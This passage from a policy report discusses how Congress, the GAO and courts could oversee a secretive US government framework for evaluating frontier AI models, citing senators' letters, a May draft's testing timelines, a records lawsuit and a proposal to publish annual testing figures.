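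The GAO could examine the work of CAISI, CISA and the Treasury and compare how each handled the same warning. The NSA would be harder to examine, because the law lets a president exempt foreign intelligence activities from the GAO's demands for records.

Members of Congress have asked the most direct questions so far. On August 4, 2026, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging models. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked how officials decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict, what standards they apply, and which legal powers they intend to use. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk reported that they warned a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese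 models.

Nearly six weeks after that deadline, the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that by then two more Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, had written to ask how much the industry had influenced it. The two cited press accounts of a May draft that would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let officials block a model.

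李 reported in Wallstreetcn that the two senators gave officials until October 19 to hand over records of meetings with companies, earlier drafts, and the answers to a 31-question survey of the industry. They also asked which risks the tests cover and what happens when a model fails. The last question is the most useful for an early-warning system, because the answer should include whom the government tells.

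All seven senators were in the minority, so officials could ignore them with few consequences. That changes in January, when Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings, issue subpoenas and write conditions into spending bills. The intelligence committees can study the classified benchmark in private. Committees that oversee hospitals or utilities may find it harder to get access to it, although they know more about the defenders.

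Courts offer a weaker check, because Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and a developer in a voluntary scheme would struggle to show that an NSA designation had harmed it. The scheme's secrecy is easier to challenge. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the undisclosed testing scheme. Public-records law protects properly classified tests from disclosure, but officials have not classified the framework. Agencies can often withhold drafts and internal advice, though they have a weaker case for withholding rules they already apply.

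Officials could address some of these concerns without waiting for a subpoena by publishing each year how many models developers submitted, how long the tests took, how many warnings went out and how quickly defenders received them. These figures could help Congress judge whether the agencies need more staff, without helping developers cheat on the benchmark.
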